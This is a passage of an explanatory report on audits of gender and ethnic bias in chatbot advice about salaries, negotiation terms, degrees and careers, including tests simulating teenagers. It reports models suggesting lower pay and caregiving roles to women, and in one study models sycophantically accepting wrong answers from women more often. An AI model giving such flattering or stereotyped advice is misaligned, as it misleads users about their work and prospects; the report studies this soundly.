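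Two answers can match a stereotype by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. In the earlier example, the model puts engineering first for 60 of every 100 boys and 40 of every 100 girls. If it puts nursing first for the rest, a random pair of answers gives the boy engineering and the girl nursing with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the reverse with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The net rate is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, which equals the gap between 60% and 40%.

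OpenAI found far lower rates. Across random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates were highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. For the other five models, the average was below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the accuracy or overall quality of answers to women and men. In the four models they compared before and after reinforcement learning, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterwards.

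The 0.1% figure is of little use for judging the advice a teenager gets about careers, because most chats give a model little opportunity to stereotype. A request to fix code, for example, will usually get the same answer whoever sends it. The 1% limit for individual tasks is more relevant, and it is still far below the 20% in the invented example. If names had commonly changed career advice that much, the study should have detected it.

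The study could have missed other biased advice. ChatGPT knew the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time, and a name is a weaker cue than "I'm a girl". The researchers also filtered out the small share of requests and answers that revealed the user's gender or race, which may have removed some openly gendered advice. Above all, the judge checked each pair of answers for a stereotype. It would probably not flag a pair in which one answer suggests $101,000 and the other $98,000, even if women consistently got the lower figure.

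OpenAI has continued to run a version of this test, including in its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 and its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6. For the GPT-5.5 report, it used more than 600 prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 0.0112, compared with 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2 and 0.0088 for GPT-5.4. If these scores are proportions, GPT-5.5's is about 1.1%, or 11% before the division. The scores show no clear improvement across the four models. They also don't establish that bias has grown since 2024, because dividing by ten is only a rough adjustment and OpenAI did not measure the rate in random chats.

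On this evidence, ChatGPT rarely responded to a user's name with blatant stereotyping in ordinary use in 2024. Small but consistent differences in its answers, and differences in response to stronger cues than a name, may be considerably more common.

### What can go wrong

Striking pairs of answers spread easily online, but Eloundou and colleagues warn that one or two answers can't support any conclusion. They give an example that looks sexist, from a version of GPT-4o mini without reinforcement learning. When asked "What is 44:4", the model mentioned infants in its answer to a user named Melissa, and chromosomes and genetic algorithms in its answer to one named Anthony.

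Even a real disparity can depend on a single word. In another of their examples, a user asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning varied with the user's name. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some", the difference disappeared. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports a similar problem with BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Across 22 ways of prompting GPT-5.5, one of BBQ's bias scores for physical appearance varied tenfold, from −0.0067 to −0.0673, although both are small on a scale from −1 to 1. The corresponding score for gender was larger and steadier, between 0.08 and 0.12.

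Names can signal more than the trait being tested. Parents' income and education influence what they name their children, so a comparison of Emily with Lakisha may partly measure how a model responds to social class. Names can also suggest an age or a religion. Using many names per group helps only if the names are matched on these other signals, as Guilbeault and colleagues did for popularity, ethnicity and age.

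Averages can hide effects that point in opposite directions. If a model suggested lower pay to women than to men for engineering jobs and higher pay for nursing jobs, the average pay gap could vanish even though the advice followed the stereotype in both fields. The *GenderBench* averages, which fall between 0.13 and 0.17 for all 12 models, similarly hide near-zero scores on hiring and high scores on invented characters. An audit should therefore report results for each kind of request as well as the overall result.

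Published audits may also overstate how biased models are overall. Pikuliak suspects that researchers, who rarely register their plans in advance, adjust their experiments until they find bias, and that tests that find none remain unpublished. Partly for this reason, *GenderBench* includes tasks on which models do well.

Finally, models change faster than journals publish. The 2024 audit of ChatGPT's salary advice and the *GenderBench* results both describe models that predate OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, propose a "fairness card" that records exactly what an audit tested. Their sample card for one small Qwen model lists the date, the version and the hidden instructions, and it rules out conclusions about other Qwen versions or finished products. Older audits remain useful evidence of how bias arises and how to detect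 it, but their numbers need retesting before anyone applies them to a current chatbot.

### What an audit for teenagers would need

Companies have begun to test their models for risks to teenagers, but mainly for risks other than biased advice. OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18 in August 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports on six categories: sexual content, self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. None of these covers stereotyped advice. The 2024 study of names did not examine age.

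A useful audit would have to test the product teenagers use. ChatGPT applies extra protections when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, and the company trained GPT-6 Astra to behave differently with such users. A researcher who writes "I'm 16" through the API may not trigger all of these differences. She would need test accounts with a teenager's settings, and probably the company's cooperation, because running thousands of conversations through an app is difficult.

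The requests would also have to change. Adult audits tend to concern salaries, job applications and qualifications that a 16-year-old doesn't have. Teenagers are more likely to ask which subjects to drop, whether a part-time job is worth it or what to do about a friend. They may also write in fragments and slang that an adult researcher would imitate badly. Real messages would be better, but collecting them from minors requires obtaining consent carefully and protecting their privacy.

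The audit would also need to vary age and gender together, since a model might treat 22-year-old women and men alike but not 16-year-old girls and boys. Comparing the gender gap at 16 with the gap at 22 takes more data, because it means subtracting one uncertain number from another. In the salary example, 200 answers per group gave a margin of error of about $1,180 for one gender gap. With the same group size, the margin for the difference between two gaps is about $1,660. The researcher would need 400 answers in each of the four groups to bring it back to about $1,180.

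Some differences in advice by age are legitimate, so researchers can't count every one as bias. People who know the field, such as school counsellors, could decide beforehand which differences the law or a teenager's situation justifies. Teenagers should help rate the tone, because an answer that seems encouraging to an adult may seem condescending to a 15-year-old. To detect omissions, the raters would also need a list of the courses, apprenticeships and grants open to someone of that age in that country, with deadlines.

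## Advice on pay and job negotiations

Researchers have audited salary advice more often than most other kinds of chatbot advice, partly because the answer can be a single number. These audits have mostly found that models suggest lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men seeking the same job. The average gap ranges from less than $1,000 to almost $16,000, depending on the model and the request. The most recent audit also found that models tell women and men to negotiate for different things besides salary.

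### The 2024 audit of ChatGPT

In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-3.5) what the opening offer in a salary negotiation should be. The candidate was a recent graduate with two years of relevant internships whom Google was hiring as a program manager in the San Francisco Bay Area. The researchers varied the graduate's pronouns (she, he, they or none), university and degree subject. They wrote half of the requests from the graduate's point of view and half from the hiring manager's. In June 2024 they sent every combination to each model 13 times, for a total of 395,200 requests.

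| Requests compared | Difference in the average recommended salary |
|---|---|
| Graduate asks: he/him compared with she/her | $783 to $1,324 higher, depending on the model |
| Hiring manager asks: "he" compared with "she" | No significant difference in any model |
| Harvard compared with the online University of Phoenix | About $11,600 higher |
| Computer science compared with history | About $18,500 higher |
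| Graduate asks compared with hiring manager asks | $4,321 to $22,907 higher |

When the graduate asked, all four models favoured men by about 1% of the salary. The models tended to answer in steps of $5,000, so an average gap of $1,000 would result if four women in five got the same figure as a man and the fifth got a figure one step lower. In three of the four models, the median figure was the same for women and men, so a woman and a man who compared answers would usually have found nothing wrong.

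Stating pronouns also changed the advice. On average, all four models gave graduates who wrote "she/her" a higher figure than graduates who stated no pronouns, although the difference was significant for only two models. The largest pronoun gap in the study, $3,936, was between "they/them" and no pronouns. The models may have been responding partly to the kind of person who states their pronouns, which makes the gender gap harder to interpret.

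The choice of model affected the recommended salary more than the user's gender did. GPT-4o recommended much higher salaries to graduates than GPT-3.5 did, and at the time ChatGPT gave people GPT-3.5 if they had not registered or had used up their GPT-4o allowance. For a graduate who didn't pay for ChatGPT, getting GPT-3.5 could easily have lowered the recommended salary more than being a woman did.

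Despite these results, the researchers declined to certify the models as either biased or unbiased. An opening offer has no correct value, because it depends on both what the job pays and how hard the graduate wants to push. It is also unclear which differences are unfair. Employers routinely pay more to graduates of famous universities, but it may be unfair for the university to matter once Google has chosen the candidate. Even a degree from the fictional Hogwarts School of Witchcraft and Wizardry raised the average suggested offer by about $1,400. Geiger and colleagues describe their audit as one that raises "matters of concern" rather than one that settles "matters of fact".

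Their caution makes sense for universities and degree subjects. The gap between "he" and "she" is easier to judge, because nothing in the request justified it and it favoured men in all four models. The gap was real but small, at least for this one job at Google.

### Why bias was weak in knowledge tests and strong in salary advice

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) compared three tasks to see where bias appears. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the small Llama model to check the scoring method, and the salary results cover only the other four.

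In the first task, the models answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, in 18 subjects such as physics and marketing. Before each question, the researchers assigned the model an identity, for example "You are a female." They compared its scores across sexes, ethnicities and types of migrant. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, which is no more than chance could produce, and only 2 remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

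The second task assigned the identity to the user, who answered a question and asked whether the answer was right. Significant differences were more common in this task, and in all of them the models accepted answers from women more often than identical answers from men, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that training has made models more agreeable towards groups that stereotypes usually target. This would be an overcorrection in the form of sycophancy, and it would not help a girl who made a mistake while revising for an exam.

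In the third task, the user asked what salary to request when applying for a junior or senior specialist post in Denver. The posts were in five fields, including engineering, law and medicine, and the models gave 30 replies for each combination. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The models often suggested substantially lower salaries to women than to men.

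The type of question probably explains much of this contrast. A physics question has one right answer, but many opening salaries are defensible, which leaves more room for associations between gender and pay to affect the answer. The first task was also a poor test of how models treat users, because it had the model play a woman or a man. A model could play both equally well and still give female and male users different advice.

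The salary result is limited because it counts significant comparisons, which shows how often groups got different figures but not how large the differences were in dollars. The explicit cue "I am a female" may also have prompted advice aimed at women.

### The $280,000 and $400,000 example

The best-known figures associated with this study come from outside its results. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that ChatGPT told a female applicant to request $280,000 and a male applicant with the same profile to request $400,000. Ivan Yamshchikov, who co-wrote the study, supplied screenshots of the two answers and told the publication that the difference in advice was "$120K a year". The answers came from OpenAI's o3, which was not among the five models in the study.

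The screenshots show one pair of answers, not an average, and an even-handed model whose figures varied widely could produce the same pair by chance. Birchtree's *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* reports that o3, given the same prompt, suggested the higher figure for the woman. Neither that single attempt nor the screenshots show whether o3 was biased.

### Ethnicity and migration status

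In the Denver test, Sorokovikova and colleagues also found that models suggested lower salaries to people of colour and Hispanic applicants, though the pattern varied between models and fields. Asian applicants had the highest average of the four ethnic groups. Models tended to suggest more to users who called themselves expatriates and less to those who called themselves refugees. Both words describe people who have moved to another country, but "expatriate" brings to mind a well-paid professional on a foreign posting. The job and level were the same, so the label was not a good reason to ask for a different salary.

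To test a worst case, the researchers then combined the identities with the highest and lowest averages in the earlier results, comparing a "male Asian expatriate" with a "female Hispanic refugee". The man got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 tests. The researchers acknowledge that few people would mention all three facts in one request, but point out that a chatbot with memory could collect them over many conversations.

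Geiger and colleagues did not state anyone's ethnicity in their prompts, but some of the universities they named suggest it. The older version of GPT-3.5 gave lower pay figures to graduates of all six historically Black colleges in the test than to graduates who named no university, by between $600 and $4,495. GPT-4 gave slightly higher figures to graduates of five of the six. Both versions of GPT-3.5 also gave some of their lowest figures to graduates of tribal colleges, which serve Native American communities. Prestige could explain part of this, since naming Eastern Michigan University, a low-ranked university that is neither historically Black nor tribal, lowered the older model's figure by $2,692.

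Kearney and colleagues used real conversations and also found that models suggested lower salaries for non-white users, but only by a few hundred dollars on average. Stating a label such as "refugee" seems to produce larger gaps than the cues people normally leave in a chat, though the studies used different models and questions.

### The Harvard and MIT audit

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) extends the question from salary to the whole negotiation. A job offer can also involve working hours, leave, shares in the company and the kind of work a person will do. Unequal advice on these terms is harder to notice than unequal advice on salary.

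In their first study, which was exploratory, the researchers based their prompts on how professionals in executive courses at two American universities had used an AI negotiation coach. They sent 6,000 open-ended requests from women and men aged 35 or 45 who were negotiating for jobs as marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants. Each user stated their gender but said nothing about children or preferences. Men got higher salary recommendations than women in all six combinations of age and occupation, by an average of $2,408 (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720).

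Women and men received similar advice on ordinary benefits, such as pensions and health insurance, but the advice on less common terms differed sharply. Answers to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Answers to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options or other equity (a share in the company). These percentages show how the mentions were split between women and men, not what proportion of women or men received the advice. Childcare support, for example, may have come up in only a small share of answers.

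For the second, confirmatory study, the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which Pikuliak notes few in this field do. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. This time only a first name and matching pronouns signalled gender.

All four models recommended higher salaries to men than to women. The average gap was $1,594 for Llama and $15,915 for Claude, with the other two in between. The pooled gap was $5,820, but the researchers advise against relying on it because it depends heavily on how the models are weighted. Cohen's d ranged from 0.14 to 0.56. If the recommended salaries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher recommendation than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time at the low end of that range and about 65%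 at the high end.

The models also gave men a wider salary range to negotiate within. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's was $57,618 wide for men and $55,093 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as encouraging men to consider more possible outcomes. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a range set as a percentage of the target widens as the target rises.

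Each model then ranked 25 employment terms from most to least important for the candidate. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men.

| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
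| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. These counts are less informative than the sizes of the differences, because moving a term such as remote work up a ranking pushes something else down. The rankings also can't show what a model would leave out, because every candidate gets all 25 terms. The open-ended answers in the first study provide some evidence of that.

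To check whether the differences followed a stereotype, the researchers had 500 US adults rate how strongly each term belongs to the traditional role of caregiver or breadwinner. By this measure the advice was stereotyped, because the more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models prioritised it for men relative to women. The correlation was −0.71 (95% interval −0.86 to −0.45). The interval is wide because there were only 25 terms, but even its weaker end indicates a clear relationship.

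Suggesting any one of these terms isn't bad advice in itself, and many women and men want remote work. But people have limited bargaining power, and a woman who uses hers to get flexible hours may never ask for equity.

The main limitation of these studies for young users is the age of the candidates. The first study used managers and consultants aged 35 and 45, so it did not test first jobs. A model might assume less about childcare when the user is 22, or it might make the same assumption even at that age, when most people would not. Geiger and colleagues tested recent graduates, but on models from 2023 and 2024. Sorokovikova and colleagues included junior posts but did not give anyone's age.

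The audit has other limits. It covers only American jobs, in English, and its second study used only names typical of white Americans. It cannot show whether the bias came from the original training text, post-training or another source, and it did not measure what people do with the advice. The researchers also warn against reading the results as a lasting ranking of companies, because models change often.

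### Could lower advice for women be realistic?

One defence of these models is that their advice reflects real conditions. Women earn less than men on average, and some employers react badly when a woman pushes for more money. An adviser who knew this might suggest that a woman ask for less so that she doesn't lose the offer or her new manager's goodwill.

Hannah Riley Bowles, who also worked on the Harvard and MIT audit, and two colleagues reported such penalties in a 2007 paper subtitled "Sometimes it does hurt to ask". Evaluators in their research penalised women more than men for starting a negotiation. Geiger and colleagues describe a cycle in which women negotiate less aggressively because they often face discrimination when they negotiate aggressively. Laboratory research has also cast doubt on the advice that women should always negotiate. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Exley, Niederle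 and Vesterlund (2020) had people play workers and firms and divide money that both had helped earn. They found that negotiating did not help women and could leave them worse off.

However, asking for less can lead to lower offers. *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024) studied more than 110,000 people on Hired.com, a recruitment site for well-paid engineering jobs, where companies see the salary each candidate wants before making an initial bid. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with comparable résumés, and companies bid 2.2% less for them. The gap in bids disappeared among women and men who had asked for the same salary.

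A change to the website provided stronger evidence that the requests affected the bids. Until mid-2018, candidates typed their desired salary into an empty box. For software engineers in San Francisco, the site then began to fill in the box with the median bid for similar candidates. Women raised their requests, and the gender gaps in requests, bids and final offers all fell to zero. Women did not receive noticeably fewer bids or final offers after the change. Roussille's most likely explanation is that women had underestimated their market pay.

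The box worked much like a chatbot that suggests an opening figure. If a suggested number can lead women to ask for more, a lower number from a chatbot might lead them to ask for less, and the employer could then offer less. The advice would help create the pay gap that supposedly justified it, and later raises set as a percentage of salary could carry the shortfall forward.

This evidence may not extend to every first job. Only 6% of the San Francisco software engineers on Hired.com had less than two years' experience, and typing a number into a form may provoke less hostility than asking a manager in person. A graduate applying to a small firm with a fixed budget could have less room to negotiate. Tadjfar and Wang, two economists at MIT, doubt that changes in workers' behaviour can close the pay gap. In their model, a few discriminatory firms lead every firm to offer women less, because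 each firm expects a woman's competing offers to be low. If they are right, better advice won't close the gap across the market, but an individual woman still has little reason to ask for less.

The audits fit poorly with the idea that models make realistic forecasts. In the 2024 audit, the ChatGPT models that suggested lower salaries to female graduates showed no significant gap between "he" and "she" when a hiring manager asked what to offer. A model that expected employers to pay women less should have shown a gap there too. The models might still have been allowing for a penalty on women who ask for more, and the two requests are not strictly comparable because they signalled gender in different ways. The Harvard and MIT audit also found gaps of $1,594 and $15,915 for the same set of jobs, and these cannot both be accurate allowances for the same penalty.

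The belief that women earn less because they are less willing to negotiate may also be out of date. Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024) challenge it in "Now, women do ask". A model trained on decades of writing about reluctant female negotiators could repeat this belief long after women's behaviour had changed.

A related defence, about job terms other than pay, is that women may value flexible hours more on average, and the models simply predict what users want. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has stated no preference is discrimination even if the average is accurate. They add that preferences depend partly on circumstances, and cite research in which gender differences in demand for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw clearly what those terms would cost them in later pay.

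Realistic advice would also have to state its assumption. "Ask for $70,000" leaves out the judgment that an employer may react badly if a woman asks for $75,000. If the advice included it, a 22-year-old could decide whether the risk applied to her employer and whether to take it. Knowing about the pay gap also doesn't determine whether the suggested figure should be higher or lower. When the blogger at Birchtree asked o3 to explain its advice to a woman, it cited the lower pay of female physicians as a reason to open 5% to 10% above the local 75th percentile, meaning the salary that three-quarters of people in the job do not exceed.

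Geiger and colleagues told the models to reply with only a figure, as did Sorokovikova and colleagues, so their results can't show how often a model would explain itself if allowed to. In ordinary use, a person can ask for the reasons, but first has to suspect that the figure needs explaining. In a Harris Poll of 2,131 US adults for Ruth AI, a company that offers AI career advice, one in three had asked AI about pay or how to negotiate it. HR Dive reports that more than three-quarters did not know that AI's advice on careers and salaries could be biased.

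## Advice on what to study and which occupation to choose

Most people choose a subject or an occupation before they negotiate a salary, and questions about that choice leave a model even more room for stereotyped advice than questions about pay. Audits that simulate young users have found that models suggest caring work more often to girls and, in most tests, technical work more often to boys. This evidence is uneven, because the studies with the clearest methods used older models and accounts of tests on newer ones give few details of how they were done.

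### An early test with children's names

Due, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated children at ages when they change schools or choose subjects. They gave GPT-3.5, through the ChatGPT website, a child's name and age and asked for ten things the child could become. The ages were 10 and 15 in English and Danish, 12 and 16 in Catalan, and 16 in Hindi. For each age in each language, they used ten common girls' names and ten common boys' names and asked eight times with each name, which produced 1,120 lists. Only the name indicated the child's gender, except in Hindi, where the wording of the request also revealed it.

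The researchers then counted the suggestions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Lists for boys' names contained significantly more of them in all four languages. In a small pilot study, John's lists contained an average of 3.6 STEM suggestions and Anna's 2.4. The main study's statistics imply a Cohen's d of about 0.7 in Danish, 0.9 in Catalan, 1.0 in English and 1.2 in Hindi. If the counts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen boy's list would have more STEM suggestions than a randomly chosen girl's about 69% of the time in Danish and 80% of the time in Hindi. The Harvard and MIT audit of salary advice found smaller values, from 0.14 to 0.56, though the two studies are not strictly comparable.

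Some differences don't show up in counts of STEM suggestions. In English, 10-year-old girls and boys got suggestions to become a specialist doctor about equally often, but 13 of the 24 for girls were "paediatrician", compared with 3 of about 25 for boys. In Hindi, girls got "teacher" more often and boys got "professor" more often. The gap in STEM suggestions tended to be wider for older children, but this change with age was statistically significant only in Catalan.

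The children in these requests stated no interests. Due and colleagues had considered adding a favourite subject, but when they tried mathematics, all ten suggestions were in mathematics, which would have made the lists hard to compare. This suggests that one stated interest can outweigh a name in determining the broad field. Gender could still affect which mathematical careers a model lists, such as teaching or finance, but the study did not test this.

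This may partly explain why Eloundou and colleagues found so little stereotyping when they varied the names in real requests for career advice, which often contain such details. Their model judge could also have missed a difference of one technical job between two lists of ten.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it raises the question of whether any chatbot's advice is worse than the advice young people would otherwise get. Due and colleagues cite research in which parents were more likely to expect sons than daughters to work in STEM, even when their mathematics results were the same. A biased chatbot might therefore be no worse than advice at home. Due and colleagues reply that people notice bias more easily in other people than in a large model. For example, a girl may know that her father has old-fashioned views, but she has no such history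 with a chatbot.

### Empathy and the choice of a degree

In *LLMs Amplify Gendered Empathy Stereotypes and Influence Major and Career Recommendations*, Dai, Ma and Wu (2026) tested language models for the stereotype that women are more empathetic than men, which might contribute to such advice. They ran three studies and registered their hypotheses in advance.

The first study, reported in Dai, Ma and Wu's preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Empathic Gender Stereotypes* (2025), compared six models with 626 adults, about half of them Chinese and half Western. The preprint lists the models as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and Baidu's ERNIE-Bot. The models and the adults read 12 short descriptions of a person, such as one who tries to comfort someone crying, and said whether that person was more likely to be a man or a woman. Each model completed the task 100 times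 in Chinese and 100 times in English.

The models chose "woman" more often than people did, by an estimated 22 to 50 percentage points depending on the language and the kind of empathy. Western participants chose "woman" 28 points more often for a character who shares other people's distress than for one who offers help, while for the models in English the difference was only 7 points. According to the preprint, researchers have found real gender differences mainly in sharing emotions, while helping depends more on the situation. The models therefore applied the stereotype to helping, where it has less basis in fact, almost as strongly as to sharing emotions.

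The task may exaggerate the gap between models and people because it allowed no answer such as "either". In a group where most people lean slightly towards "woman", some will still choose "man". A model with a similar lean may answer "woman" nearly every time, which makes it look more prejudiced than any individual in the group.

In the second study, the researchers assigned the models a female or male identity before giving them the same task. Models with a female identity chose "woman" more often, by 22 points for descriptions of helping in English. This is hard to interpret, since a model playing a woman may just pick a character who resembles the role. Overall, the models also gave more stereotyped answers in English than in Chinese. The preprint suggests grammar as one possible reason, because English marks gender in its pronouns and some nouns, while Chinese more often leaves it to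 context. The texts available in each language may also express different beliefs about women and men.

Only the third study tested advice. In its prompts, a high-school student unsure about the future asked the models to rank 16 university majors, and in a separate request 16 occupations, from most to least recommended. The student was female, male or of unknown gender. Half of the options, such as nursing, psychology, education and clinical medicine, required a lot of empathy, and the other half, such as physics, mining engineering and accountancy, required less.

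The table gives odds ratios derived from the study's published estimates. A value above 1 means the models tended to rank the high-empathy options above the low-empathy ones, and a value below 1 means the opposite.

| Request | Girl | Gender unknown | Boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majors, in English | 23 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Majors, in Chinese | 14 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Occupations, in English | 15 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
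| Occupations, in Chinese | 12 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The models gave girls and boys clearly different advice. In English, the advice for boys differed more from the default, meaning the advice given when the student's gender was unknown. By default, the models strongly favoured high-empathy majors. They favoured them somewhat more for girls and hardly at all for boys. A boy who might enjoy teaching or psychology would have found those subjects higher on his list if he had not mentioned his gender. In Chinese, the rankings for both girls and boys differed considerably from the default.

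The effect of language also did not fully match the first two studies. The difference between girls and boys was larger in English for occupations but larger in Chinese for majors. A model may therefore show less bias in one language on a simple association task but still give more biased advice in that language.

These odds ratios are very large, partly because of how the researchers set up the test. The student supplied no marks or interests, so gender was almost the only information the models could use. The models also had to rank 16 options without ties, even if they had no strong preference. A student who supplied school results would probably see a smaller difference.

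It is less certain that beliefs about empathy caused the difference. Most of the high-empathy options are fields where many women work, and most of the others are technical fields dominated by men. According to the preprint, men make up less than a third of the workforce in education, nursing and social work in China. A model that associated such fields with women, but not with empathy, could have produced much the same rankings. Accountancy is one of the few options that could separate the two explanations, because it is on the low-empathy list but most Chinese accountants are women, according to the census figures in the sockpuppet audit. A better test would include many such jobs, as well as high-empathy jobs held mostly by men.

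### Five models in 12 countries

*The illusion of AI, an uncomfortable reflection* (2026) covers more of what young people ask about. LLYC, a communications consultancy, published it in March for International Women's Day. The consultancy wrote 100 open-ended questions about subjects such as friendship, heartbreak, self-esteem and studies, and sent them to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3 8B. The simulated users were aged 16 to 20 or 21 to 25 and lived in Spain, Portugal, the United States and nine Latin American countries. Another 14 questions called for a short answer, such as a number or a profession.

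According to LLYC, the models recommended engineering to males twice as often as to females. They recommended health careers to females three times as often as to males, and the social sciences up to three times as often. When users asked whether they could make money doing what they loved, the models' ideas for boys included graphic design and an online business. For girls, they included posts about fashion and urban dance, and collaborations with brands.

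Some findings run against gender stereotypes. The models encouraged girls to acquire digital skills 23% more often than boys, and told boys to improve their listening and empathy six times as often as they told girls. The second result may be an overcorrection, or it may reflect another stereotype, that boys don't listen.

For most of this advice, LLYC reports only how much more often the models gave it to one gender, not how often they gave it. "Three times as often" could mean 60 answers in 100 compared with 20, or 3 compared with 1. The first would affect a large share of the young women who asked, while the second could easily be chance if the sample were small. The report has no significance tests or confidence intervals to help distinguish these cases. LLYC also published only sample questions, not the full prompts, so other researchers cannot repeat the test.

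The number of answers is unclear too. If LLYC had sent 100 questions to five models for two genders, two age groups and 12 countries, even one answer to each would have made

100 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 12 = 24,000.

LLYC reports a total of 9,600. That fits two models if both genders asked every question, or four if only one gender asked each question. Gemini is missing from the chart of how often each model answered boys and girls differently, which suggests that not every model is in every result. There may be a simple explanation, but the report does not give one.

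LLYC analysed the open-ended answers largely by looking for recurring words and grouping them into 34 themes. This is a reasonable way to find patterns in thousands of texts, but longer answers tend to touch on more themes, and LLYC does not say whether it adjusted for length. With 34 themes and 12 countries, there are 408 possible comparisons between girls and boys, and about 20 would look significant by chance alone. This weakens the report's many claims about single countries, such as the claim that models used "I" with girls in Colombia 68% more often than with boys.

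The best-known figure comes from LLYC's press release *AI amplifies gender bias for young women* (2026), which reports that models described young women as fragile in 56% of cases. The report puts this at almost four times the rate for boys, but its male figure, 16%, measures something else: the share of answers that portrayed men as "resilient, invulnerable". That figure comes from profiles such as a single father and a man accused of harassment. LLYC created ten profiles of this kind that it acknowledges have no equivalent in the other gender, and the female ones include a victim of gender violence. A model that calls her vulnerable may be responding to the violence rather than to her gender.

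The claims have nevertheless spread beyond LLYC. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the study in its incident monitor under the title *AI Language Models Reinforce Gender Stereotypes and Inequality Among Young Women* (2026). According to the monitor's AI-generated summary, the models' advice harmed the self-perception of women aged 16 to 25 in 12 countries. LLYC used simulated users and did not measure anyone's self-perception.

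LLYC's main conclusion about careers may still be right. It agrees in direction with the results of Due and colleagues and of Dai and colleagues, who used different models and published their prompts. LLYC's report is therefore some evidence that the pattern persisted in models from 2025, but its exact ratios are too unreliable to quote as measurements.

### Plan International's test of ChatGPT

Plan International, a children's rights organisation, released a report on ChatGPT and teenagers in October 2026. According to *Selvitys* (2026), an article in the Finnish magazine Demokraatti, the report draws on a test of ChatGPT 5.3, a survey of about 100 young people on four continents, and an analysis of a larger dataset on how young people use AI.

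ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who said they were girls, and careers such as doctor and firefighter to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than girls, which is consistent with most of the salary audits.

The suggestion of medicine to boys is compatible with LLYC's finding that models recommended health careers mainly to girls. "Health" includes nurses and surgeons, so a model could recommend the field more often to girls but its best-paid jobs more often to boys. An audit that counts broad fields can miss stereotypes about the rank of jobs within them. Dai and colleagues' division has the same weakness, because it puts doctors and nurses together in the high-empathy group.

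Plan also found differences in advice on health and mood. Demokraatti reports that ChatGPT sometimes warned girls about eating disorders but never warned boys. For weight control, it more often suggested walking and dancing to girls, and strength training and competitive sport to boys. *La IA aconseja música a las chicas y deporte a los chicos* (Europa Press, 2026), a Spanish news agency story apparently about the same test, reports a similar contrast in advice to teenagers who felt sad and useless, with music for girls and sport for boys. LLYC also found that models answering emotional questions recommended exercise to boys up to twice as often as to girls. Two separate organisations have reported this pattern, but neither has published statistics for it that would show how large the difference is.

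Plan ran the test in a private browser window so that earlier conversations could not influence the answers. This also made the test less like ordinary use. A teenager who is logged in may have memory switched on, which Eloundou and colleagues linked to more stereotyping, but may also get the extra protections that OpenAI gives minors. The test could therefore have shown either more or less stereotyping than such a teenager would see.

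The press account does not include the prompts, the number of times Plan repeated them or the share of answers that followed each pattern, so readers cannot tell whether the differences are due to chance. OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by the time Plan's findings appeared.

The survey covered different questions from the test. More than half of the respondents used AI for emotional support, and most thought that AI companies did too little to protect young people. Sisó (2026), in *Un nuevo informe revela sesgos de género en la IA*, a report for the Spanish broadcaster Antena 3, adds that Plan found gaps in ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers. With 100 people, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the survey gives only a rough picture of young people's views. It cannot show whether any respondents received biased career advice.

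### Encouragement that marks a girl as an exception

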